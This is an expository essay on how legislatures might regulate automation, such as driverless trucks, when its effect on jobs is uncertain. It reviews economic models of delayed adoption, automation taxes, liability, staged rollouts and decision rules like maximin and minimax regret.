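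In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change how it develops but does not know which changes it will want. By the time the harm is visible, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, the legal scholar Wansley argues that American law makes waiting for evidence riskier. Before an agency can issue a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, answer objections, compare costs with benefits and prepare to defend the result in court. An agency that lacks the facts tends to postpone the rule. Meanwhile the new industry consolidates, hires lobbyists and employs more people, who then have a stake in the technology. By the time the agency has its evidence, the industry may be strong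 enough to block the rule. Wansley supports this account with case studies of fracking and e-cigarettes, but acknowledges that it can't be proved in the abstract.

In those cases, a few firms faced a large and scattered public. Workers who stand to lose their jobs are sometimes better organised. The Teamsters existed long before California allowed driverless trucks, so the industry will not easily outmanoeuvre them while they still have many members. But the union will weaken if drivers leave the trade, and no union represents the young people who would have become drivers.

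Rules can become entrenched in the same way. If a limit on driverless trucks preserves 50,000 driving jobs, the drivers will defend it even if researchers later find that it prevents more jobs in warehouses and shops than it saves in driving. The people who would have held the warehouse and shop jobs won't know they lost them.

### When evidence arrives with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the strongest formal case for delaying a technology. In its model, every sector can adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful effects, which the paper calls a disaster. Its examples include mass unemployment, disinformation and cyber attacks.

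If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. Each year without one therefore makes people more confident that none is coming, whether or not anyone is using the technology. When a disaster strikes, sectors that never adopted the technology are safe. Some of the sectors that did can switch back, and the rest have to live with the damage.

A sector should adopt once this year's gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is:

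N − O > µλη × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1)N/(r − G)]

N and O are the sector's annual output with the new and old technologies, G and g are the rates at which those outputs grow, and r is the discount rate. µ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Damage is d times the new technology's output. The product µλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the total cost of being stuck over all future years. It is the sum of the old technology's output that the sector gives up and the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

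Suppose µ is 20 percent, λ is 5 percent a year and η is 50 percent, so the chance of getting stuck this year is half a percent. With a discount rate of 4 percent and an old technology that grows by 2 percent a year, a sector where d is 1 would lose 50 times the old technology's present output if it got stuck. The expected loss this year is half a percent of that, or 25 percent of present output, so the sector should adopt the new technology only if it is at least 25 percent more productive than the old one. This requirement falls as quiet years pass and µ declines.

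Acemoglu and Lensman use these numbers in their own example, with damage ranging from one to five times output and two technologies that start out equally productive. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. The condition gives these dates for three sectors, provided that no disaster has struck:

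| Damage as a multiple of output | Adoption if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| 2 | Year 29 | Year 37 |
| 5 | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Faster progress brings adoption forward in the least harmful sector and delays it in the other two. When a technology grows quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. The damage to a stuck sector grows just as quickly, so avoiding it matters more.

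The dates depend on rough inputs. The 20 percent chance of disaster, for example, is double the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk, not employment. The value of d matters even more. If d is 1, the harm from unemployment cancels everything the sector produces with the new technology. That might fit an economy-wide collapse in employment, but it is far too high for trucking, where drivers lose part of their earnings and goods are still delivered.

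When damage is smaller than output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should speed up adoption, and that every sector should adopt eventually. Some delay is still worthwhile, because a sector that gets stuck with the new technology early has given up a good old one for something hardly better. They also find that when the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance of large damage lengthens the best delay. The case for holding back driverless trucks for decades therefore depends on a belief that they could do enormous harm, though a short delay can be justified without it.

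### When evidence comes only from use

Regulators learn nothing by waiting if people can discover the harm only by using the technology. Environmental economists argued about this long before AI. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that comes only from development and information that people can gather without it. Companies have to drill wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of forest plants without clearing the forest. The need for information is therefore a reason to drill a few wells, but to hold off on clearing the forest.

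In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that AI is more like the oil. In the model, a regulator chooses how much of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability µ, AI is harmful and full adoption also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so full adoption would reveal for certain whether AI is harmful.

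Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full adoption is then worth b − µd in the first period. In the second period, the regulator continues only if AI has proved harmless, which adds δ(1 − µ)b, where δ is the weight given to the later period. The total is positive if µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). With b = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.9, that cutoff is 1.9/2.9, or 0.655. A regulator who could learn nothing would adopt only if µ were below 0.5. At µ = 0.6, for example, the regulator expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.36 in the second. (The January 2024 draft prints d − δb in the denominator, which would put the cutoff at an impossible 1.73.)

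If adoption is irreversible, discovering the harm can protect only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted. As the share that adopts in the first period, x, rises, the chance of discovering the harm rises, but the share that can still be protected, 1 − x, falls. The value of learning is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), which is zero if nobody adopts or if everybody does. When the ordinary gains and losses from adoption are included, the best intermediate share is 1/2 + (b − µd)/(2δµ(d − b)), which is 78 percent at µ = 0.4.

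With the same values for b, d and δ, the best first-period adoption is:

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 0.52 | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn leads an optimistic regulator to adopt less and a mildly pessimistic one to adopt more. But the gain from caution can be small. At µ = 0.4, adopting 78 percent is worth only about 5 percent more than adopting everything.

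Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, but leave that case to future work. They defend their own assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. That seems reasonable for disinformation, which researchers can study in a laboratory. But *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, lists the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without deploying the technology in a real market.

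### What trials can show about jobs

Some effects on jobs do show up in a trial, while others require most of a market to adopt. The effects also differ in how easily anyone could reverse them:

| Effect of driverless trucks | Smallest setting that shows it | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Driving hours saved per load | A few routes | Easily, while the drivers are still available |
| Extra work in loading, dispatch and repair | A few depots | Easily, unless companies have rebuilt the depots |
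| Growth in freight as prices fall | A region where most companies have adopted | Slowly, because customers reorganise around cheap freight |
| Lower pay for the remaining drivers | A regional labour market | Slowly, and the lost earnings are gone |
| Fewer people training as drivers | A region, over several years | Only by training new people |
| Jobs created in unrelated trades | The national economy | Slowly, because those jobs now support other people |

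A legislature could require evidence on the first two effects before general release, at little cost. But a trial on a few routes cannot measure the net employment effect.

Even wide use does not produce the clear signal Gans assumes. If every region adopts driverless trucks in the same year and employment falls, the cause could be the trucks or a recession. Researchers could measure the harm to telephone operators because AT&T had converted cities at different times. Beyond a certain point, further adoption provides less evidence about jobs because fewer places without the technology remain for comparison.

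Suppose a researcher compares average employment among 50 similar regions, between those that have adopted the trucks and those that have not. The comparison is most precise when 25 regions have adopted. With only 5, the margin of error is about two thirds larger, but that may be worth accepting because the trucks affect a fifth as many regions. If all 50 adopt, no comparison is possible. Fisher and Hanemann make a related point about land, that the right amount of development depends on how much is needed to obtain the information. As at the California ports, adopters may also take customers from the other regions, which would make the trucks look better for employment than they are.

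Learning from use also takes time. In the industry studies, employment took three to eight years to adjust to higher productivity. Drivers who lost their jobs at the start of that period might no longer want them by the end, so adoption that was reversible in its first year may be irreversible by the time the evidence is available. Early figures on hiring and hours would give a regulator some warning before then.

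A single state can sometimes learn by waiting even if the country as a whole cannot. While California prohibited large driverless vehicles, its officials could watch what happened in states that allowed them. For California, that evidence arrived with time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But it existed only because other states had allowed the vehicles, and if every state waits for the others, none of them learns. Gans notes that this kind of spillover usually leads to too little learning.

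A pause before general release is most useful for collecting records of existing work that officials cannot reconstruct later. If officials don't plan to collect any, a six-month pause gives up the benefits of the trucks for that time without giving the legislature any new information.

### Making firms pay for harm afterwards

A legislature could let firms adopt a technology and make them pay for any harm that follows, instead of restricting it in advance. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares such liability with taxes and bans in a model with two competing technologies. Each may be harmful, and people find out by using it.

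Suppose the first version of a machine yields 10 a year, an improved version would yield 20, and each causes 15 a year in harm. After subtracting the harm, the first version loses 5 a year and the improved one gains 5. A ban on using the machine would stop both versions, but a tax of 15 a year would stop only the first and leave engineers a reason to develop the second. The choice between a ban and a tax also matters for employment, because a machine that removes jobs while it is expensive may add them once it becomes cheap.

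If a rival machine has a 40 percent chance of doing the same harm, a tax on proven harm alone does not apply to it, so too many firms will choose it. If firms are liable for whatever harm occurs, they expect to pay 0.4 × 15, or 6, for the rival's harm and consider that when choosing a machine. In the model, liability does at least as well as the tax, and the tax does at least as well as a ban. Bans become more attractive if the harm is so large that even the improved machine is not worth having.

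Liability is poorly suited to lost jobs. A court can establish that a truck hit a car, but it may not be able to tell whether a driver laid off in 2030 lost the job to the employer's own driverless trucks, to a rival's or to a recession. Courts also do not generally make a company compensate workers who lose out to its cheaper competition. Gans treats harm as a pure loss to society, but some of what drivers lose goes to customers as cheaper freight. A company that had to pay for all the drivers' losses, with no credit for jobs created elsewhere, might reject trucks that would benefit the country overall.

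The company may also be unable to pay. Gans assumes that a firm can't owe more than the technology earns, and finds that this limit can distort which technology firms choose. If the rival machine earns 10, its owner expects to pay 4 (0.4 × 10) instead of 6. Lost careers make the problem worse because the full loss may take ten years to appear, and the company may have closed by then. A charge for each layoff would remove the need to prove harm, but it would miss workers at rival companies and young people who were never hired.

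### Staged rollouts and expiry dates

A legislature can also let a technology spread in stages and use the evidence from each stage to decide on the next. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox": sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely, and the others must wait until a set date. In their model, firms bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt too early and sometimes in the wrong order. A tax at the same rate for every sector can slow adoption but cannot change its order, while a well-chosen sandbox can do both. They prove that at least one such policy is always better than leaving firms alone.

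To apply this to jobs, officials would have to rank uses of the technology by how much they could hurt workers. They can do that more reliably than they can predict total employment. Driverless trucks would rank low on routes where companies can't find drivers and high in a town where most households depend on driving.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a similar two-stage procedure for individual AI products. The regulator first decides whether to release a product at once or test it in a restricted setting, then uses the results to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also favours small-scale experiments over a pause, because they can reveal harm while there is still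 time to limit it.

Wansley would combine experiments with a temporary moratorium. An agency would restrict a technology outside the experiment. This would preserve the comparison and keep the industry from becoming entrenched. When the experiment ended, the agency would have to start making a permanent rule or lift the moratorium. The proposal covers health, safety and environmental risks, so an agency could not use these powers to protect employment unless a legislature gave it that task.

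For driverless trucks, the law might open a fifth of a state's freight regions, chosen by lot, to the trucks in the first year and require every freight company to report its hours, pay and hiring. It could include a sunset clause, which would end the limit on a fixed date unless the legislature voted to renew it. This would make the limit harder to entrench, because its supporters would have to win a new vote once the evidence was in. The date has to leave enough time for the evidence to appear. Two years would be enough to measure driving hours, but probably too short to see whether cheaper freight had created other jobs.

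This design gives companies in the chosen regions an advantage over companies elsewhere, and both sides will lobby as the expiry date approaches. It also delays cheaper freight in four fifths of the state. A legislature that thinks serious harm unlikely may reasonably decide that the evidence does not justify these drawbacks.

It can also reduce the harm from a wrong decision. The state could pay driving schools to stay open during the rollout, so that companies could hire drivers again if the trucks disappointed. Gans mentions social security and education as ways to limit the damage from lost jobs. If such help cut d from 2 to 1.5 in the earlier example, full reversible adoption would be worth trying at up to a 79 percent chance of harm, compared with about 66 percent without the help.

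## Can slowing automation be justified when its effect on jobs is unknown?

A legislature might slow the adoption of driverless trucks to learn from their use, or because displaced drivers need time to find other work. Employers have little reason to consider that need. But most economists would first ask why a fall in drivers' pay calls for regulation at all, since competition lowers somebody's income every day.

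### When a lower wage is a market failure

Suppose a freight company buys driverless trucks, and the pay of the region's remaining drivers falls by $1,000 a year. Their loss is a pecuniary externality, a loss that one party's decision causes others through prices or wages. Unlike factory smoke, which damages neighbours' health, the fall in pay only moves money, because the companies that still employ drivers save the $1,000 that each driver loses and may pass it on to their customers. Economists therefore don't normally count such a loss as a market failure. A new bakery causes the same kind of loss when it takes business from an older one, so taxing all such losses would mean taxing competition.

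This reasoning assumes that everyone makes the same trade-off between money now and money later. Suppose a delay in buying the trucks would raise a driver's income by $1,000 this year and lower it by $1,200 in five years. A driver who can borrow at 2 percent is better off without the delay, because he could borrow $1,000 now and repay $1,104 in five years. A driver who is behind on the rent and can't get a loan may prefer the delay. The freight company discounts the future at the market interest rate and ignores how badly the driver needs the money now. It may therefore automate at a time that harms drivers more than it helps anyone else.

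Insurance would also solve the problem, but drivers can't buy it against a threat that they all face at once.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) build these conditions into a model of the whole economy. Machines can take over only some occupations. Workers in the automated occupations get chances to move at random times, and some are unemployed for a while before starting in a new occupation. Those who move are permanently less productive because some of their skills are useless in the new occupation. Workers can't borrow or insure themselves against automation.

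In Beraja and Zorzi's model, firms buy machines until the last one is barely worth buying at the market interest rate. Much of the gain from that machine comes only after displaced workers have settled into jobs where they produce more, but the workers are harmed before then. If a firm does without the machine, its owners lose almost nothing and the workers have more income in the years when they need it most. Beraja and Zorzi prove that the government should therefore tax automation temporarily, even if it doesn't want to redistribute income. Most earlier arguments for taxing robots assumed that it did.

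They then fit a more detailed version to American data from 1980, when about 56 percent of workers had routine jobs. Without a tax, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy slows this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, peaks at around 7 percent after a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

For workers in the automated occupations, the policy is worth the same as a 0.80 percent rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent, which leaves an overall gain of 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper had put the overall gain much higher, at 4 percent. In the published version, it stays between 0.19 and 0.29 percent when they vary their assumptions. The model supports slowing automation somewhat, but the expected gain is small.

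A regulator using this argument has to know which machines displace workers, how long those workers take to find comparable jobs and whether they have savings or credit in the meantime. Beraja and Zorzi note that driverless vehicles and automated checkouts tend to displace people on low or middle incomes, many of whom have little saved. AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people who can borrow more easily, so the argument is stronger for truck drivers than for programmers.

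Slowing automation does not require a new tax. Many governments subsidise investment for other reasons, and Beraja and Zorzi say that governments could instead reduce the subsidy for automation while workers adjust. Congress could start by narrowing the gap between taxes on machines and taxes on labour.

### A tax that fades as workers leave

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) reach a similar policy with a different argument. In their model, a new machine can do some kinds of work at a cost that falls over time, and people who still do that work can earn no more than the machine costs. If the machine does an hour's work for $20, they earn $20 an hour. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises both figures to $22. The tax therefore helps exactly the workers who have not yet found better work, and officials do not have to identify them.

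Lehr and Restrepo infer from earnings data that only 2.7 percent of American workers in routine jobs affected by automation moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, about three quarters of them would still be in those jobs after ten years. The best tax on the machines is 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, and it then declines because fewer workers remain in those jobs to benefit.

The early tax ranges from about 7 to 16 percent across four scenarios, depending on what workers can do to protect themselves. It is lowest when they can borrow freely and share the risk of being stuck. It stays above zero even then because this argument, unlike Beraja and Zorzi's, relies on the judgement that a dollar matters more to someone who has lost income than to someone who has gained it.

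A low tax does little damage because the machines it deters were barely worth buying. If purchases fall in proportion to the tax, a tax ten times as high wastes a hundred times as much output but helps workers only about ten times as much. The first few percent of tax therefore bring workers the most benefit for each unit of output lost.

Slower invention would not necessarily help. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if the technology had advanced at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax in place. Slower progress makes every machine in use more expensive and brings in no revenue. By the same logic, paperwork that added 10 percent to the cost of each driverless truck would protect drivers' pay about as well as a 10 percent tax, but it would waste the money that the tax would collect. A legislature that accepts this argument should tax the use of the trucks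 rather than slow their development.

The regulator has to know how far the machines push down pay, how much worse off the affected workers are than everyone else, and how many of them remain in the trade. These vary by trade. In one scenario, the best tax for 1996 is 4.5 percent on technology that replaces clerks and 6.1 percent on technology that replaces production workers. If protection discourages people from leaving, the tax should fall faster, and Lehr and Restrepo find that in some cases it should have become a subsidy by 2020, to reward those who had moved.

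The two models imply similar taxes, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both pairs of economists fitted them to the economist Guido Matias Cortes's estimates of how pay in routine jobs fell over the following decades. A legislator in 1985 could not have known those figures, and one who wanted to tax driverless trucks today would likewise have to start with a guess and revise it as wage data came in.

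### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms can automate more than is good for their own profits, because displaced workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings on wages, but other firms bear most of the loss in sales when those workers spend less.

In their model, the excess is the share of tasks that competing firms automate minus the share that would maximise their combined profit. It equals

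ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

- N is the number of firms, which are all alike.
- k measures how quickly it becomes more expensive to fit AI into the work as a firm automates more of its tasks.
- w is the wage for one task.
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on this industry's products.
- η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers get back, through new jobs, benefits or other sources.
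- ℓ is therefore the spending that the industry loses for each task it automates.

The formula comes from comparing where a single firm stops automating with where firms deciding together would stop. If AI does a task at cost c, automating it saves w − c. A single firm bears only 1/N of the lost spending, so it stops when the cost of fitting in one more task reaches w − c − ℓ/N. Firms deciding together would count all of the lost spending and stop when that cost reaches w − c − ℓ. The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/N), and dividing by k turns it into a share of tasks. The excess is zero when N is 1 because a monopolist has no rivals to harm.

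A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task would remove the excess automation. A tax on profits would not, because it takes the same fraction of profit however much a firm automates, so the most profitable choice stays the same.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, workers spend half their income in the industry, there are seven firms and k is 1. The results then depend on η:

| Share of lost wages replaced (η) | Spending lost per task (ℓ) | Tasks that firms automate | Tasks that would maximise joint profit | Correction per automated task |
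|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 65% | 35% | Tax of 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 68% | 55% | Tax of 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 70% | 70% | None |
| 1.3 | −0.15 | 72% | 85% | Subsidy of 0.13 |

When η is above 1, displaced workers have more income than before and spend more. Each firm ignores the extra sales that its layoffs bring to its rivals, so firms automate too little, and the right correction is to subsidize automation.

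Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the values in the first row for illustration, not as estimates. These values imply a tax that doubles the price of AI, far more than the 5 to 10 percent in the other two models.

The argument also depends on what happens to the money that workers lose. It goes to the owners of firms, who spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. If the owners' extra saving lowers interest rates, other people may borrow and invest it, and total spending holds up. The damage to rival firms is then an ordinary pecuniary externality, matched by gains elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that this adjustment stalls when interest rates are already near zero, or when the loss of income lasts so long that displaced workers can't borrow to cover it. They add that owners may spend their gains on luxuries that mass-market firms can't quickly switch to making. A regulator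 would have to judge whether these conditions hold, as well as the value of η.

### Which arguments survive ignorance about jobs

In the models of Beraja and Zorzi and of Lehr and Restrepo, displaced workers eventually find other work, so automation has no lasting effect on total employment. The models still support a tax on automation because of what those workers lose before they settle elsewhere. If driverless trucks turned out to create many jobs, drivers would probably move sooner and the best tax would be lower. A legislator therefore has a reason to tax automation even without knowing how high the tax should be.

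Beraja and Zorzi's argument depends on workers wanting to borrow because they expect to earn more later. A driver who will never again earn a good wage has no higher future income to borrow against, so access to credit would not help. If the trucks left drivers permanently poorer, the case for slowing adoption would have to rest on concern for the people who lose, as it does for Lehr and Restrepo.

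Not knowing η weakens the argument about lost customers more, because the right correction could be either a tax or a subsidy. ℓ falls linearly as η rises, so its average depends only on the average of η. If a legislator thinks η is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.3, the tax of 0.13 in the first case and the subsidy of 0.13 in the second cancel out, so the best correction to set in advance is zero. This holds as long as the legislator is sure of the other numbers and firms automate some but not all of their tasks.

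However, η measures income, not jobs. Suppose 100 drivers each lose a job that paid 1, and get no benefits. If all of them find new jobs that pay 0.8, employment is unchanged but η is 0.8, which calls for a tax. If only 70 find new jobs but those pay 1.5, employment has fallen but η is 1.05, which calls for a small subsidy. A legislator could therefore have a good idea of η without knowing the net effect on employment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that η has consistently been below 1 in past displacement. If so, even odds are the wrong starting point.

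But their definition counts only the income that displaced workers get back. It omits other people's gains, such as those of a person who gets a warehouse job because freight has become cheaper and so has more to spend. The effect on firms' sales across the whole economy depends on the income that automation adds for everyone minus the income it takes away, which is about as hard to predict as the number of jobs. A legislator can therefore be almost certain that drivers will lose income and still not know whether lost spending justifies a tax.

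*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models one scenario in which automation lowers the income and consumption of low-skilled workers, and another in which productivity gains dominate and total output and consumption rise. The results also change substantially with how easily people move into skilled work, so a forecast of productivity alone would not be enough to decide whether to slow automation.

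### What displaced workers lose

The evidence that displaced workers fall behind for years is much firmer than any forecast of total employment. Using Cortes's data, Lehr and Restrepo find that Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16 percent slower wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers. Moving to other work spared them only about 30 percent of the fall in relative pay in their old occupations.

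Imports can displace workers much as machines do. Lehr and Restrepo cite research by Autor and co-authors on American industries that faced new competition from China. Between 1992 and 2007, the average worker in an exposed industry lost half a year's earnings in total relative to workers elsewhere, or about 3 percent of annual earnings each year.

Beraja and Zorzi cite a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, which found that displaced workers' earnings fall and later recover only in part. Braxton and Taska more recently found the same pattern among people who change occupation because of new technology. Beraja and Zorzi also cite studies showing that people who lose their jobs try to borrow, but often can't keep up their spending or pay for retraining. Savings are little help to many of them. The median American household had only $1,714 in liquid wealth in 2010, according to a figure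 quoted by Lehr and Restrepo.

Some of these studies compare exposed workers with others, so they show that exposed workers fell behind, but not necessarily that they became poorer. Nearly all the evidence also predates modern AI. A displaced programmer may have more savings than a welder did in 1985, or may find that AI is spreading through every other job they could take.

### Finding the affected jobs

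The doubt about whether officials can tell which machines replace workers applies to all three proposals. Beraja and Zorzi reply that their tax varies only with the date, so the government doesn't need to know which workers have lost their jobs or which occupations have been automated. They also point to governments that have already singled out automation. South Korea reduced a tax credit for it, Nevada taxes transport companies that use autonomous vehicles, and the Swiss canton of Geneva considered a tax on shops with automated checkouts.

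They concede that AI software may be harder to identify. As an alternative, they suggest requiring firms that automate to pay severance, or charging them higher payroll taxes after layoffs. Officials can count layoffs more easily than they can classify software, but a firm could avoid the charge by not replacing people who leave.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would have tax authorities use payroll records, compulsory reporting and audits of firms' purchases to administer a tax on automation. They argue that even a badly measured tax would help, because the loss from setting it wrongly grows with the square of the error. In their model, any tax below twice the right one is better than none. But this argument assumes that the right correction is a tax, and if it is a subsidy, any tax makes matters worse.

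### Work that moves abroad

If a country taxes automation, firms may automate elsewhere and sell to it from there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this and say it strengthens the case for international agreements or for border charges like those some governments use for carbon. Either would take years to negotiate, and many of the workers would already be displaced by then. The models of Beraja and Zorzi and of Lehr and Restrepo don't let firms avoid the tax by relocating, so their tax rates may be too high for industries in which firms can relocate.

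This objection applies little to domestic trucking, although a state that acted alone might lose depots to its neighbours. It is much stronger for customer service or software, which companies can buy from almost anywhere.

### Paying workers directly

If the concern is drivers' lost income, the government could compensate them directly, for example through wage insurance. Lehr and Restrepo agree that there would be no reason to tax the machines if the government could direct payments to exactly the right people, but they doubt that it can. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by trade, but deciding who qualifies is costly and subjective. For each dollar of earnings that workers lost to imports, the programme's payments rose by less than a cent.

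More generous support for everyone on a low income would reach displaced workers, but it would also reward people who chose to work less. In Lehr and Restrepo's calculations, the best response to automation raises income tax by only about one percentage point to fund such support and leaves the tax on machines almost unchanged. They also find that the tax on machines should be lower and end sooner with the existing safety net than with none.

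Loans would deal more directly with workers' lack of credit. Beraja and Zorzi reply that the government would later have to raise taxes to recover the money, which could push the poorest workers into default.

They also estimate the cost of replacing their tax with wage supplements. To help the average worker in an automated occupation as much as the tax would, the supplements would need a present value of $19,116. The total would be about $1.1 trillion, compared with $27.6 billion for the trade programme if it continued at its 2022 budget.

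That comparison makes direct support look worse than it is. The $1.1 trillion is a cost to the treasury, but most of it goes to workers as income, so it is not lost to the country. The total is also large because it covers more than half of the 1980 workforce. The Teamsters say that driverless trucks threaten about 400,000 people in California, and the same payment to each of them would cost about $7.6 billion. Truck driving is one of the easier kinds of work to identify, which makes it practical to tax driverless miles, but also to pay the drivers.

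## How can a policy be chosen without agreed probabilities?

Legislators who can't agree on how likely driverless trucks are to reduce employment may still agree on what to do about them. Decision theorists have devised several rules for such choices, some of which need no probabilities. But legislators who accept the same facts can reach opposite decisions if they follow different rules.

Suppose the legislature can allow the trucks, block them, or allow them and support the drivers who lose their jobs. The payoffs in this table are invented and combine everything the legislature cares about, including cheaper freight, employment and the cost of the policy. Blocking the trucks leaves things as they are, so its payoff is set at 0.

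| Policy | Payoff if jobs grow | Payoff if jobs shrink | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | −6 | −6 | 6 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Allow with support | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Support costs 1 if jobs grow, but it cuts the loss from 6 to 1 if they shrink.

### Three rules for the same table

A legislator finds a policy's expected value by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. If p is the probability that jobs grow, allowing the trucks is worth 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6. Allowing them with support is worth 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1. Blocking them is always worth 0. Allowing the trucks with support is therefore the best policy if p is between 0.1 and about 0.83. A legislator whose p is below that range would block the trucks, and one whose p is above it would allow them without support.

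That range is wide enough to settle some disagreements. In the legislature described earlier, half the members put the chance of a net loss of jobs at 20 percent and the other half at 80 percent. The optimists value support at 7 and plain permission at 6.8. The pessimists value support at 1 and plain permission at −2.8. All of them would vote for support, although they still disagree about how likely the trucks are to cause a net loss of jobs.

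Maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, uses no probabilities. A legislator who follows it chooses the policy whose worst payoff is highest, which here means blocking the trucks.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also needs no probabilities. Regret is the gap between a policy's payoff in a scenario and the best payoff available in that scenario. If jobs grow, the best payoff is 10, so blocking has a regret of 10 and support has a regret of 1. If jobs shrink, the best payoff is 0, so allowing the trucks has a regret of 6 and support again has a regret of 1. A legislator who wants to minimize the largest regret chooses support.

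Maximin and minimax regret lead to different decisions because only minimax regret counts a missed gain as a loss. Maximin favors blocking the trucks because doing so never makes anyone worse off than today, but minimax regret also counts the 10 forgone if jobs would have grown.

### How easily the case for blocking fails

A maximin argument for blocking ignores both the size of the possible gain and the evidence for it. If the payoff from growth were 1,000 instead of 10, a legislator following the rule would still block the trucks. A trial that made growth far more likely would not change the decision either, unless it ruled out the bad scenario. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which concerns models that combine the economy and the climate, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

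The argument also depends on blocking being harmless. Suppose the innovation is customer-service software, and foreign firms that use it take business from domestic firms that are barred from using it. If blocking therefore yields −3 when jobs shrink, the worst payoff is −6 for allowing, −3 for blocking and −1 for support, so maximin also selects support. The same is true for any blocking payoff below −1. The choice under minimax regret doesn't change, because the largest regret is still 10 for blocking and 1 for support.

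### Allowing the innovation in some places

A legislature without money for support could allow the trucks in some places and block them in others. The economist Manski (2009) argues for this kind of mixed policy in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*. He imagines a fatal disease with two possible treatments. Only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or nobody, but one that gives each treatment to half the people is certain to save half.

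With trucks, suppose a share x of the state's regions allows them. If jobs grow, the state misses 10 for every region that stays closed, so its regret is 10(1 − x). If jobs shrink, its regret is 6x. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at x = 10/16, or 62.5 percent. The largest regret is then 3.75, compared with 6 for opening every region and 10 for opening none. Manski's general formula for the best share is

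(U − W)/(U − L),

where W is the known payoff of the existing arrangement, and U and L are the best and worst payoffs the innovation might have. The share is always between 0 and 1 when the better choice is unclear. Someone who simply maximised expected value would open either every region or none, with the switch at p = 0.375.

Partial adoption also produces evidence, and Manski would recalculate the share as it arrives. In his example, pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the existing programme, and a new programme could produce an average anywhere from 0 to 4. The formula assigns 32.5 percent of pupils to the new programme. After a year, 90 percent of those pupils have passed their first grade, so their average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share rises to 40 percent. It reaches 100 percent once the full results show that the new programme is better. In the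 truck example, the share would rise to 83 percent if evidence raised the worst possible payoff from −6 to −2, or fall to 25 percent if evidence instead lowered the best possible payoff from 10 to 2.

This differs from the usual practice with new drugs, which regulators keep off the market until a trial shows that they work. Manski sees no inherent reason to weigh wrongly accepting an innovation differently from wrongly rejecting one.

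The 62.5 percent figure depends on payoffs growing in proportion to adoption. In freight they may not, because customers reorganise only once cheap freight is widespread. If the gain were 10x² and the loss still 6x, half adoption would bring only a quarter of the full gain, and the best share would rise to about 74 percent. Manski acknowledges that the method can fail altogether when one person's treatment affects everyone, as with carbon emissions.

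*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008), a related paper, makes an exception for large fixed costs. If opening even one region required an inspection service that cost 4, the largest regret would be 6.25 under the best partial rollout and 6 under blocking, so blocking would be slightly better.

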